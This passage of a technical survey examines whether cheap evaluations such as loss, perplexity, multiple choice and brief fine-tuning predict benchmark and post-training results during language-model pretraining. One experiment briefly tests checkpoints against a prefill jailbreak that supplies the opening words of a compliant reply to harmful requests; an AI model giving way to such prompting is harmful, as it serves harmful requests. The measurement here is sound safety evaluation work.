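They trained 33 small models, with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on each mix and measured their loss, in bits-per-byte, on several collections of text. They extrapolated these losses to models with up to 31.2 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, about 20 times the largest size and 340 times the largest token count in the experiment. They then converted the losses into scores on 13 benchmarks, including GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU, using a weighted sum of the losses for each benchmark. They fitted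 these sums on checkpoints from earlier experiments, with a method that sets most weights to zero.

One input is what the team calls the answer loss, the model's loss on answers it has written itself. Despite the similar name, this is not a reference likelihood. A confidently wrong model has a low answer loss, and measuring this loss requires a slow generation step that isn't normally needed to compute a reference likelihood.

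The predictions for 31.2 billion parameters reversed the order measured at 1.5 billion. At 1.5 billion, the instruction-heavy mix averaged 40.5 and the web-heavy mix 36.6, and the instruction-heavy mix led at every checkpoint tested. At 31.2 billion, the predicted averages were 57.4 for the web-heavy mix, 56.7 for the mathematics-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy mix. The team therefore based its production models on the web-heavy mix.

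The reversal may be real, since practice with instructions could help small models most and broad web text could help more at larger sizes. But the second step could also have caused it. Instruction data can raise benchmark scores by making the format familiar, without lowering the loss on general text to match. A conversion fitted on other mixes would then underestimate the instruction-heavy mix's scores at every size. The team could check this by feeding the measured losses of the three 1.5-billion-parameter models into the second step. If it failed to reproduce the instruction-heavy mix's lead of 3.9 points, the predictions for larger models would be doubtful too. *K2-Horizon* describes no such check in its account of the decision. Scores from the finished models alone could not settle the question, because the team did not train the other two mixes at full size.

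### Perplexity as a general yardstick

In late 2026, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is a likelihood-based measure, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Unlike reference likelihood, which scores the answers to a benchmark, perplexity covers ordinary text.

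OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on code from its own software. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Such a change would be hard to see on a benchmark where models already score close to the maximum. But this trend compares different released models, so it can't show whether perplexity changes in step with scores on written answers from one checkpoint of a training run to the next.

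Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit that companies promise not to cross until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and as a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection follows from the fact that loss describes only the base model, so it stays the same however much the model improves in post-training.

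Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in perplexity. The analysis compared open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data. If this result also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

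This objection matters less to a developer monitoring pretraining, because no post-training comes between the loss and the score. But loss falls almost continuously, while particular abilities can stall or decline. In the forecasts for Olmo 3 7B, loss on web text predicted final accuracy no better than the step count did, whereas statistics on solutions to the benchmark's own questions predicted it better on average. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity "a good candidate for one such metric", which allows for tests of specific abilities as well.

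## Whether checkpoint scores predict results after fine-tuning

Developers seldom offer a base model to users. They choose a checkpoint and train it further, so they care most about its score after that training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and a program or another model rewards the better ones.

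Predicting a checkpoint's score after fine-tuning is harder than predicting its score on another format of the same question. A multiple-choice test and a written test of one checkpoint both measure the same weights θ. If F is the fine-tuning procedure and S is the score on the expensive test, the developer wants to know S(F(θ)), the score of weights that do not exist until someone runs F. That score also depends on F, so the best checkpoint to fine-tune on one set of training examples may not be the best for another.

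Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints because they may gain different amounts. Suppose one checkpoint scores 45 and gains 15 points, while another scores 40 and gains 22. The first leads before fine-tuning and trails by 2 points afterwards. Every score here is exact, so a more accurate test of the base model would not have prevented someone from choosing the wrong checkpoint.

### A short fine-tuning run as a test

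The most direct remedy is to fine-tune each checkpoint briefly and test the result. *No Second Run* describes doing this during the pretraining of 801-30B-A3B. The fine-tuning mix has 6.33 billion tokens, with 5% for following instructions and the rest split almost equally between mathematics, science and code. The developers fine-tuned 23 checkpoints, using two passes through the data for the 13 earlier ones and one pass for the ten later ones. The total was about 228 billion tokens, or 2% of the main run. A large project can spare that much compute, but it is far more than a multiple-choice test needs.

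The table shows the last six of the 13 earlier checkpoints. They fill the first six places both before and after fine-tuning.

| Trillion tokens | Base score | Rank | Score after fine-tuning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 60.96 | 3 | 65.34 | 6 |
| 4.6 | 60.94 | 4 | 65.98 | 4.5 |
| 5.3 | 61.41 | 1 | 66.22 | 3 |
| 6.0 | 61.31 | 2 | 65.98 | 4.5 |
| 6.5 | 60.92 | 5 | 66.61 | 2 |
| 7.0 | 60.76 | 6 | 66.83 | 1 |

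The checkpoint with the best base score ranked third after fine-tuning, and the one with the sixth-best base score ranked first. Judged by base scores, training seemed to stop helping at about 4 trillion tokens, but fine-tuned scores rose by another 1.5 points. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, base scores again stayed flat, near 65, while fine-tuned scores rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A developer who watched only the base scores might have ended the run early or changed a data mix that was still working.

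The Spearman correlation between base and fine-tuned scores was 0.80 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for the ten later ones. The number of training steps predicts the fine-tuned scores better. Its rank correlation with them, calculated from the published scores, is 0.96 in both groups. Controlling for step count, the partial rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores is −0.06 in the earlier group and 0.14 in the later one, so for these checkpoints the base score added almost no information beyond the step count. The checkpoint with the best base score had a fine-tuned score 0.6 points below the best in the earlier group and 1.1 points below the best in the later one. The latest checkpoint in each group had the best fine-tuned score.

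The base and fine-tuned scores may disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. The base scores average 22 benchmarks, while the fine-tuned scores average 13 chosen for models that can follow instructions. The base benchmarks may have levelled off sooner. Testing the fine-tuned checkpoints on the original 22 benchmarks would separate this explanation from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The developers also fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed. The fine-tuned score fell by 0.9 points between two neighbouring checkpoints earlier in the run, so the 0.6-point gap between first and third place could be noise. The upward trend over many checkpoints is much better supported than any single change of rank.

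The latest checkpoint is not always the right one to fine-tune, either. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes fine-tuning successive checkpoints on a dataset of conversations. Longer pretraining kept lowering their loss on new examples from that dataset. On a different set of conversations, the loss levelled off or rose slightly, and late checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with the final one. The last part of pretraining seems to have added little for this use.

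A single short fine-tuning run also measures only one point on a curve. *No Second Run* therefore describes a second measure, which the developers call learning aptitude. They fine-tune a model on one subject, test it at several points along the way, and fit the line

s(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀),

where N is the amount of fine-tuning data and N₀ the amount at the first test. The starting score is b, and k is the gain from ten times as much data. Reaching a target score s* then takes

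N* = N₀ × 10^((s* − b) / k).

An invented model P has b = 50 and k = 4, and another invented model, Q, has b = 44 and k = 8.

| Fine-tuning data | N₀ | 10 × N₀ | 100 × N₀ | 1,000 × N₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50 | 54 | 58 | 62 |
| Model Q | 44 | 52 | 60 | 68 |

P would score higher after a short fine-tuning run, and Q after a long one. Q needs about a third as much data as P to reach a score of 60, but about three times as much to reach 52. So neither model has more potential in general, and developers have to choose an amount of data or a target score before they can compare them. The line cannot rise forever, because scores stop at 100%, and extending it far beyond the tested range is risky. The developers of 801-30B-A3B used these curves to compare different models and left the comparison of checkpoints to future work. They had not yet done full post-training, so it is unknown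 whether their short fine-tuning run ranks checkpoints in the same order as full post-training would.

### Which rankings survive fine-tuning

Developers who choose between training recipes need the ranking of models to hold after fine-tuning. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixes, which combined web text, code and reference works in different proportions. They fine-tuned all the models on the same instruction data and tested them on 20 benchmarks before and after. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the two scores across the nine mixes.

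The correlation between checkpoint scores and results after fine-tuning averaged about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. Science and common-sense benchmarks such as HellaSwag and PIQA were the most reliable predictors. Two language tests, WiC and MultiRC, had correlations below 0.3 at both sizes. For the smaller models, the correlation was negative on WinoGrande (−0.31) and on MNLI (−0.34), which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

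Fan and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reorganises how models handle subtle questions of language, but noise is a simpler explanation for at least some of the low correlations. With nine mixes, the 95% interval around −0.34 runs from −0.82 to 0.42, so the true correlation could well be positive. Models this small, trained on only 12 billion tokens, probably score close to chance on MNLI, and noise would then pull the correlation towards zero. The averages over many benchmarks are better evidence than the list of good and bad benchmarks.

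They also tracked confidence, the probability that a model gives to the answer it picks, whether right or wrong. In the small models, confidence before fine-tuning had a correlation of almost 0.7 with confidence after it, which was higher than the equivalent correlation for accuracy. In the large models, the correlation for confidence was only about 0.4. Measures based on probabilities are often smoother than accuracy during pretraining, but this one was less predictive of its value after fine-tuning in the larger models.

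Base scores predict fine-tuned scores even less well when the two come from different benchmarks. On average, the base score on one science benchmark correlated with the fine-tuned score on another at only 0.25 for the larger models and −0.15 for the smaller ones. This supports the suspicion that part of the disagreement in the 801-30B-A3B run comes from the different benchmark collections.

Wang and colleagues, who combined checkpoint merging with pass@k in *MaP*, measure the survival of rankings with the pairwise ranking reversal rate. It is the share of model pairs that change order:

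PRR = [2 / (M(M − 1))] × Σ 1[(aᵢ − aⱼ)(bᵢ − bⱼ) < 0],

where M is the number of models, aᵢ is model i's rank before fine-tuning, bᵢ is its rank afterwards, and the sum covers every pair once. A rate of 0 means that fine-tuning left the order intact, and 0.5 is what random rankings would give. Without ties, the rate is one minus the decision accuracy.

In one study, researchers trained 12 small models with different strategies, such as varying the learning-rate schedule, and fine-tuned them all identically. When they scored each problem by one greedily decoded answer, half of the 66 pairs of models changed order after fine-tuning, so the base scores were useless for choosing a model. With pass@16, only 15 pairs (22.7%) changed order, and the rate fell steadily as they allowed more attempts. For random rankings of 12 models, the rate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so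 22.7% is unlikely to be luck, although the size of the improvement is uncertain. If they also used pass@16 for the fine-tuned models, part of the improvement may come from less noise in the fine-tuned scores.

Pass@16 could predict the fine-tuned score well because it also counts problems the model solves only occasionally, and fine-tuning can make those successes reliable. A greedy score misses them, and models with 243 million active parameters probably solve few problems on the first attempt.

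*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) applies this idea to a live pretraining run, monitoring ordinary accuracy together with the difference between pass@16 and pass@1, which it calls the sampling lift. The lift alone would be misleading. A model that solves every problem 5% of the time has a pass@16 of 56% and a lift of 51 points. A model that always solves 56% of the problems and never solves the rest has a lift of zero, although it is far better. Measuring the lift also takes about 16 times as much generation as sampling one answer per problem.

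### Sudden swings behind level scores

Checkpoints with equal benchmark scores can behave very differently under a more demanding test. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen and colleagues showed Olmo 3 32B a series of solved arithmetic problems whose answers counted up from 1 to 32, followed by a question such as 68 − 62. A model answers 33 if it continues the series and 6 if it calculates. They compared the probabilities of the two answers, so the model did not have to write anything.

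The checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens got 81% of these questions right. The score fell to 0% at 2.19 trillion tokens and was back to 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Scores on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematics problems and general knowledge, stayed level throughout pretraining. Ordinary questions contain no misleading pattern, so they cannot show which of the two routes the model would take when the routes lead to different answers.

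One more training step hardly changed the model's answers, so the last batch of data did not cause the swings. Merging checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. Averaging the scores would not help much, because a developer has to fine-tune a particular set of weights, and the 54% average of the three checkpoints above does not describe any of them.

Scores on related questions also differed in stability. In one test, the model read roughly 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, it named the person correctly about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as who the person's doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. A developer who used the first question as a substitute for the others would have missed these swings.

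To test whether this matters after fine-tuning, Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on most of their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. They fine-tuned both on mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The first scored 36.3% and the second 29.8%. After a general fine-tuning that included some safety examples, they tried to make both models answer harmful requests by supplying the first words of a compliant reply. The first model resisted 53% of the time and the second 21%.

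These differences are large for two checkpoints with nearly the same scores on ordinary benchmarks. A steady benchmark curve may therefore mean that the benchmark does not detect differences that matter after fine-tuning, even if its scores have a high Kendall correlation with training time.

But two checkpoints from opposite ends of a ranking are weak evidence that the toy tests can predict results after fine-tuning. Chance alone would put two checkpoints in the right order half the time. On the commonly used set of 198 GPQA questions, a gap of 6.5 points amounts to 13 questions. Yamaguchi and colleagues found with BLiMP that a clear advantage at one checkpoint can vanish over several. The toy tests do have some further support, because the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens also beat others sampled around the two, as well as the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining. A convincing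 test would involve fine-tuning perhaps 20 checkpoints chosen without regard to their scores, then checking whether the toy tests predict the results better than ordinary benchmarks and the step count do.

### When reinforcement learning follows

Even a score measured after fine-tuning can fail to predict results after further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of what the model had already been trained on. They then fine-tuned all six identically. The copies scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability. But after the same further training, their results differed widely, both with reinforcement learning and with a method that trains on pairs of better and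 worse answers. A short fine-tuning run like the one for 801-30B-A3B would not have revealed these differences.

Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, explain one way in which a higher score can make a worse starting point. They studied GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that draws a group of g answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and right answers count 1 and wrong ones 0, the expected variance within the group is

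p(1 − p)(g − 1) / g.

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. In groups of eight answers, the variance in correctness averages 0.22. Another model has a 99% chance of solving each of 60% of the problems and a 1% chance of solving each of the rest. Its pass@1 is higher, at about 60%, but its variance averages only 0.009 on every problem, so it has about 1/25 as much to learn from.

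Long fine-tuning can produce the second kind of model, because it makes answers more and more uniform. Aphale and Liu compared Qwen2.5-Coder-3B starting points with different amounts of fine-tuning, up to almost six passes through the data. The best pass@10 that reinforcement learning reached fell from 0.81 to 0.48 as the amount of fine-tuning increased. Pass@1 before reinforcement learning correlated negatively with the outcome, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have been worse than choosing at random. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) also warns that high scores after fine-tuning can mislead. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from similar findings that developers should judge a checkpoint by its potential in post-training as well as by its immediate accuracy.

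In other experiments, rankings held. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with extra midtraining scored 2.0 points higher than its counterpart on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning, and 2.6 points higher after 20 steps of reinforcement learning. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents prepare checkpoints, which then all go through the same reinforcement learning for up to five hours. Final scores largely reflected the starting checkpoint. Rewards rose mainly for weak checkpoints, such as the untrained base model, whose reward rose from 0.002 to 0.131. Rewards stayed flat or fell for checkpoints that already answered in the expected format.

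Both results come from short training that could change little, so they are compatible with the reversals. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* acknowledges that twenty steps are too few to measure what reinforcement learning adds, and the experiment used a single seed. Weak checkpoints caught up in *Singularity-Bench*, which suggests how a longer training stage could narrow the gaps.

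### Predicting the gain

Scores before and after training can correlate strongly even when the starting score poorly predicts the gain from training, because the final score includes the starting score. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) measured this for individual problems. It covers 18 post-training runs from two 1.5-billion-parameter base models, on competition mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved.

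Separate runs from the same base model largely agreed on which problems improved. Duan used this agreement to calculate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the average gain that any predictor could be expected to reach. It was 0.95 for one base model and 0.91 for the other. The best single predictor was how often a larger model solved the problem, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. It explained 30% and 24% of the predictable variation, calculated by dividing each correlation by its ceiling and squaring the result. The best predictors of final accuracy explained 54% and 58%.

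The base model's scores predicted the gain less well. Its success rate on a problem correlated with the gain at 0.19 and 0.29, and the average likelihood it gave to a correct solution at 0.26 and 0.18. The gains of another post-trained version of the same base model predicted the gains of a new run better than all these measures combined. Developers might therefore learn more from fine-tuning one checkpoint than from running extra tests on many untuned ones. But the correlation between the two base models' gains was only 0.25, and nobody has shown how well such results carry over between checkpoints of one run.

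Some researchers look for a checkpoint's potential by testing small changes to its weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tests 1,000 small random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The density of solutions near a model is the share of these changes that improve its performance on a task. Larger models had a higher density, which may be why fine-tuning improves them so readily. The comparison covers finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints. Using this method to monitor training would also take a lot of compute. Testing 1,000 altered copies on all of GSM8K, with 100 tokens per answer, would take about 132 million forward passes per checkpoint.

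Fine-tuning can also damage abilities a model already has, and two checkpoints with the same loss can lose different amounts. The damage depends on how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* compares pretraining methods that steer models towards weights where the loss rises more slowly. These methods reduced forgetting by up to 80% in models with up to 150 million parameters. A short phase of such training reduced forgetting by 31% when researchers later fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on mathematics.

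Developers may be able to estimate this tolerance from a checkpoint. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports a statistic, calculated on the tokens a model predicts correctly, that indicates how much random change in its weights the model can tolerate before its loss rises noticeably. Across 72 checkpoints of small models, the statistic had a rank correlation of 0.83 with this tolerance. The correlation rose to between 0.87 and 0.93 among models trained with the same optimiser, so the statistic is more useful for checkpoints of similar runs than for comparing different training methods. However, fine-tuning doesn't change the weights at random, so a checkpoint that tolerates random changes well may still lose abilities when fine-tuned.

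## When a cheap format can stand in during training

How closely a cheap format must agree with an expensive one depends on what the developer is using the scores to decide. A developer watching for a failing run needs a score that drops or lags when something goes wrong, and it hardly matters whether 60 in the cheap format corresponds to 20 or 30 in the expensive one. But that 10-point difference could change the answer when the developer is judging whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

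| Use | Agreement needed | How to check it | Cost of a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failing run | Both formats drop, or fall behind an earlier run | Runs with known faults | Wasted training, or one unnecessary expensive test |
| Comparing two recipes at equal training | Both formats pick the same winner | Pairs of runs that differ only in recipe | The worse recipe goes into the main run |
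| Choosing a checkpoint | Both formats agree on small differences late in a run | Late checkpoints of earlier runs | Usually a point or two |
| Deciding whether a capability has passed a set level | The cheap score gives an accurate expensive score near that level | Prediction errors on checkpoints around the level | Development continues without the necessary safeguards |

### Noticing that a run has gone wrong

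When Hugging Face discovered the fault in SmolLM3 after 1 trillion tokens, the loss was still falling and the benchmark scores were still rising. If scores in two formats had both kept rising, they would have had a high within-model correlation, and neither curve would have looked alarming. The team noticed the problem by comparing SmolLM3's scores with those of an older model, SmolLM2, at the same stage of training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it had better data and 3 billion parameters to SmolLM2's 1.7 billion.

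The cheap format can detect this kind of fault only if it shows the same gap between two runs as the expensive one after the same number of tokens. Developers could check this by training small models with deliberate faults, such as repeated data or a badly set learning rate, and counting how many each format detects. Hangya and colleagues did not run such a test, so their correlations do not show how reliably multiple choice would detect a failing run.

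Sudden drops are easier to define. Suppose the noise in each cheap score has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the difference between scores at consecutive checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.4. If the developer investigates every fall of more than 2.8 points, they will get about two false alarms per 100 checkpoints when the true score stays level. They will catch a true drop of 3 points at the first checkpoint after it only about 55% of the time.

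The developer can make the alarm more sensitive, because the expensive test will correct a false one. By Hangya and colleagues' timings, running all four of their written benchmarks on one checkpoint of a 7B model takes about 6 GPU-hours. Training SmolLM3 took about 25,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. The two figures come from different chips, but checking even hundreds of false alarms would take less compute than training for another trillion tokens with an undetected fault.

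Some faults show up in the training software's measurements before they affect a benchmark. *No Second Run* describes a pilot run in which two layers divided their work very unevenly among their experts, the parts of the network that each process only some of the tokens, even though the average over all layers looked normal. Developers get such measurements without running any benchmark, so they can check them much more often than scores in either format.

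### Comparing recipes and choosing checkpoints

When developers compare two training recipes, the cheap format only has to pick the same winner as the expensive format. The two runs should have trained on the same number of tokens and reached the same point in their learning-rate schedules. To validate the cheap format, developers need to score several pairs of runs in both formats, with the runs in each pair differing only in recipe. If the formats pick the same winner in nine of ten independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for decision accuracy still runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

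Small trial models often cannot write answers well enough for their scores to be useful. Hugging Face considers writing an answer too difficult for most models in short trials, and leaves GSM8K and HumanEval out of its trials of 1-billion-parameter models. Developers cannot check whether the formats agree at that size, because scores on written answers are at their floor. They have to check instead whether small models' scores on the cheap format predict larger models' scores on written answers.

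A new recipe can also change the relationship between the formats, so it makes sense to pick two or three recipes with the cheap format, train them for longer, and compare their written answers before the main run. Hugging Face gives similar advice about scale. In its experience, developers can confidently reject a change that hurts a small model, but need longer trials before they adopt one that helps.

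Choosing among late checkpoints requires agreement on much smaller differences. Suppose five late checkpoints have these scores.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score | 61 | 64 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| Written score | 41 | 43 | 42 | 44 | 43 |

Choosing by the cheap format gives checkpoint 2, which scores 1 point below the best checkpoint in writing. A random choice would score 1.4 points below the best on average, so the cheap format helps only a little. Repeating this comparison on earlier runs shows whether the cheap format helps consistently. If the developer is going to fine-tune the chosen checkpoint, the comparison should use scores after fine-tuning.

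The cheap format can reduce 20 checkpoints to a shortlist of five. Running the four written benchmarks on those five would take about 30 GPU-hours for a 7B model, so the developer hardly needs a substitute for them at that stage.

### A procedure for checking the cheap format

Before the run starts, the developer should fix the prompts and scoring rules for both formats. The developer should then test both on the same early checkpoints, spaced evenly through training, and check whether the scores are above the floor and below the ceiling. On 1,000 four-option questions, guessing gives 25% with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a model should score above 29%, about three standard errors above guessing, before anyone interprets its progress. For written answers, a reasonable minimum is nine solved problems, a count with a standard error of about three. That is 0.7% on GSM8K and 5.5%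 on the 164 problems of HumanEval.

The expensive format may take a long time to reach this minimum. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, which introduces a competition for better early tests, states that most scientific benchmarks cannot separate models well during the first few hundred billion tokens. Until then, the developer can run the check on checkpoints of an earlier model, as long as they later repeat it on the current one.

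Once both formats give usable scores, the developer should correlate the changes in scores from one checkpoint to the next as well as the scores themselves. If only the scores correlate, repeating the calculation with every second checkpoint removed helps to show whether noise is hiding real agreement between the changes.

The developer then fits a curve that converts cheap scores into written ones, and tests it on later checkpoints. In this invented example, the first six checkpoints have cheap scores of 40, 43, 45, 49, 51 and 54, and written scores of 10, 12, 13, 16, 17 and 19. A straight line fitted to them is

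predicted written score = 14.5 + 0.645 × (cheap score − 47).

The next four checkpoints play no part in the fit.

| Checkpoint | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score | 55 | 55 | 57 | 60 | |
| True written score | 19 | 20 | 21 | 24 | |
| Predicted from cheap score | 19.7 | 19.7 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 |
| Trend of written scores, continued | 20.8 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 26.2 | 2.5 |
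| Last written score, unchanged | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 2.0 |

The last two rows need no cheap test at all. The first of them continues the average gain of 1.8 points per checkpoint, and the other assumes that nothing changes after checkpoint 6. The cheap format is useful here because it detects that progress has slowed, which the earlier written scores could not reveal. Its advantage over the better of the two simple methods is

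1 − 0.54 / 2.0 = 0.73,

so it removes 73% of the error. If this figure were close to zero or negative, the developer could save the cost of the cheap test as well. The regression of Hangya and colleagues lacks this comparison.

Four predictions from one run are a weak test, and a straight line may not fit at higher scores. The developer should therefore repeat the written test on a schedule, such as every tenth checkpoint, and check the prediction error each time. If the error is much larger than before, they can test the checkpoint midway between the last two scheduled tests, then keep halving the range. This takes at most four more tests to find where a lasting break between the formats began, if the training software kept the checkpoints and noise does not obscure the break.

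Written tests are also needed just before and after any change of data, learning rate or training stage. SmolLM3 trained on 8 trillion tokens of general data, then on 2 trillion that included better mathematics and code data and some question-and-answer data. For the final 1.1 trillion, Hugging Face lowered the learning rate and added instruction and reasoning data. A conversion fitted in the first stage could easily fail in the last, because the data and the learning rate changed together and the new data may have made some answer formats more familiar. Testing just before and after both stage changes requires only four extra written tests.

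### How much time the cheap format saves

Hangya and colleagues timed three Pythia models on a single GPU. Averaged over the three models, multiple choice was 2.1 times as fast as written answers on GSM8K and 131 times as fast on HumanEval. The last two columns of the next table show the GPU-hours needed to test 100 checkpoints, based on their times for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

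| Benchmark | Average speed-up | Written test every time | Multiple choice every time, written test every tenth time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.1 | 45 | 26 |
| SQuAD | 5.5 | 240 | 63 |
| TriviaQA | 13.4 | 80 | 14 |
| HumanEval | 131 | 232 | 25 |
| All four | 10 | 597 | 129 |

The paper reports an average speed-up of more than 35 times, but most of that comes from HumanEval, and the other three benchmarks average only 7 times. For a developer who runs all four benchmarks, the total time falls by a factor of 10, or by a factor of 4.6 if they still run the written tests at every tenth checkpoint.

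The calculation is easy to adapt. If the cheap format is s times as fast and the developer runs the expensive one at every nth checkpoint, the share of the original time that remains is

1/s + 1/n.

Running the written tests only at every tenth checkpoint can cut testing time by at most a factor of 10, however fast the cheap format is. For HumanEval, the ten written tests take 23 of the 25 GPU-hours, so a faster cheap format would save at most 2 more.

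On GSM8K, multiple choice is hardly worth using. Running the written test on every second checkpoint would take 23 GPU-hours, compared with 26 for the mixed schedule, and would give 50 written scores instead of ten. Reference likelihood is a better substitute because it takes only 3.9 minutes per checkpoint and, on this benchmark, tracked the written scores better than multiple choice did. Combining it with written tests at every tenth checkpoint would take 11 GPU-hours.

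The time multiple choice saves on HumanEval depends partly on the test settings. Hangya and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens per answer and used different software for the written and multiple-choice versions. The written test took about 139 minutes for both the 2.8B and the 6.9B model, which suggests that something other than model size limited the speed. A shorter token limit or more efficient software could make written tests much faster, so multiple choice would save less time.

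For a large training run, the saving is small compared with the compute used for training. Even at the 7B speeds, the 597 GPU-hours for all the written tests would be about 0.2% of the GPU time Hugging Face spent on the main run of SmolLM3. The team also ran evaluations on idle spare processors, which it kept ready to replace any that failed. In such a project, getting results faster may matter more than saving compute.

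For small trials, however, the test format can noticeably affect the total compute. One of Hugging Face's standard trials, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, takes about 300 GPU-hours. At the speeds for a 1B model, running the four written tests on 20 checkpoints would add 33 GPU-hours, or 11%, while multiple choice would add only 3. These comparisons are rough because they mix graphics cards of different speeds. Still, the difference between formats adds up over more than 100 trials.

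Preparing wrong options also takes work, but developers need to do it only once per benchmark. Fraunhofer IIS offers ready-made multiple-choice versions of several benchmarks in a public repository, EvalShortcut. It recommends keeping the slow tests for occasional spot checks.

### What developers do in practice

*Olmo 3* uses the Base Easy suite, which measures bits-per-byte on correct answers, for models with fewer than about a billion parameters. For decisions in the final pretraining run and midtraining, it uses the Base Main suite, which reports the usual scores, including those for written answers and code. To decide where each suite is useful, the team tested 25 small models from an earlier scaling study and 70 open models, covering training compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations. Base Easy separated the small models, and the large models still had room to improve on Base Main.

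This shows that each suite is sensitive in its own range, which is necessary for one to stand in for the other, but the two could still favor different training recipes. The team also kept four benchmarks out of development and ran them only after release. Held-out benchmarks like these can reveal whether months of decisions have overfitted the models to the tests that guided them.

*Olmo 3* leaves BoolQ out of its benchmark suite because the scores were too noisy, as models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. It keeps CruxEval, a test of predicting what code will do, but reports it separately because the test's noise would have dominated the coding average. For other coding tests, it samples more answers to make the scores steadier, which improves the expensive format instead of replacing it.

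Base Main also includes Gen2MC, a set of multiple-choice versions of five short-answer benchmarks. The rank correlations between the two formats, calculated from the published scores of 12 finished models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, are 0.47 on DROP, 0.40 on Jeopardy, 0.33 on SQuAD, 0.17 on Natural Questions and 0.09 on CoQA. With 12 models, none of these correlations differs significantly from zero.

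These correlations are much lower than those Hangya and colleagues found across models on TriviaQA and SQuAD, probably in part because the 12 models are closer in strength. They don't measure agreement within a run, but they show how poorly multiple choice can rank similar models, which are the hardest to compare when choosing between training recipes. The written scores may also be unreliable. Qwen2.5 7B scored 93.5 on CoQA by multiple choice but only 40.5 when it wrote its answers, perhaps because of how it worded them. The paper reports both versions, which is safer than treating either as a substitute for the other.

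Hugging Face uses the completion format for small trials and adds the label format in the main run, because models learn to answer with letters late in training. After post-training, it mainly uses written answers. To save time, it uses only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks in its trials, but its 3-billion-parameter trials use all of GSM8K and HumanEval.

Open Evals' guide *What is model evaluation about?* gives numerical criteria for choosing benchmarks for early training. They come from Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, which examined 185 tasks in nine languages. A benchmark's score should have an average rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the training step, be at least three standard deviations above chance, and have a signal-to-noise ratio above 20. The ranking of models should also stay stable from one step to the next, though the guide sets no minimum for this.

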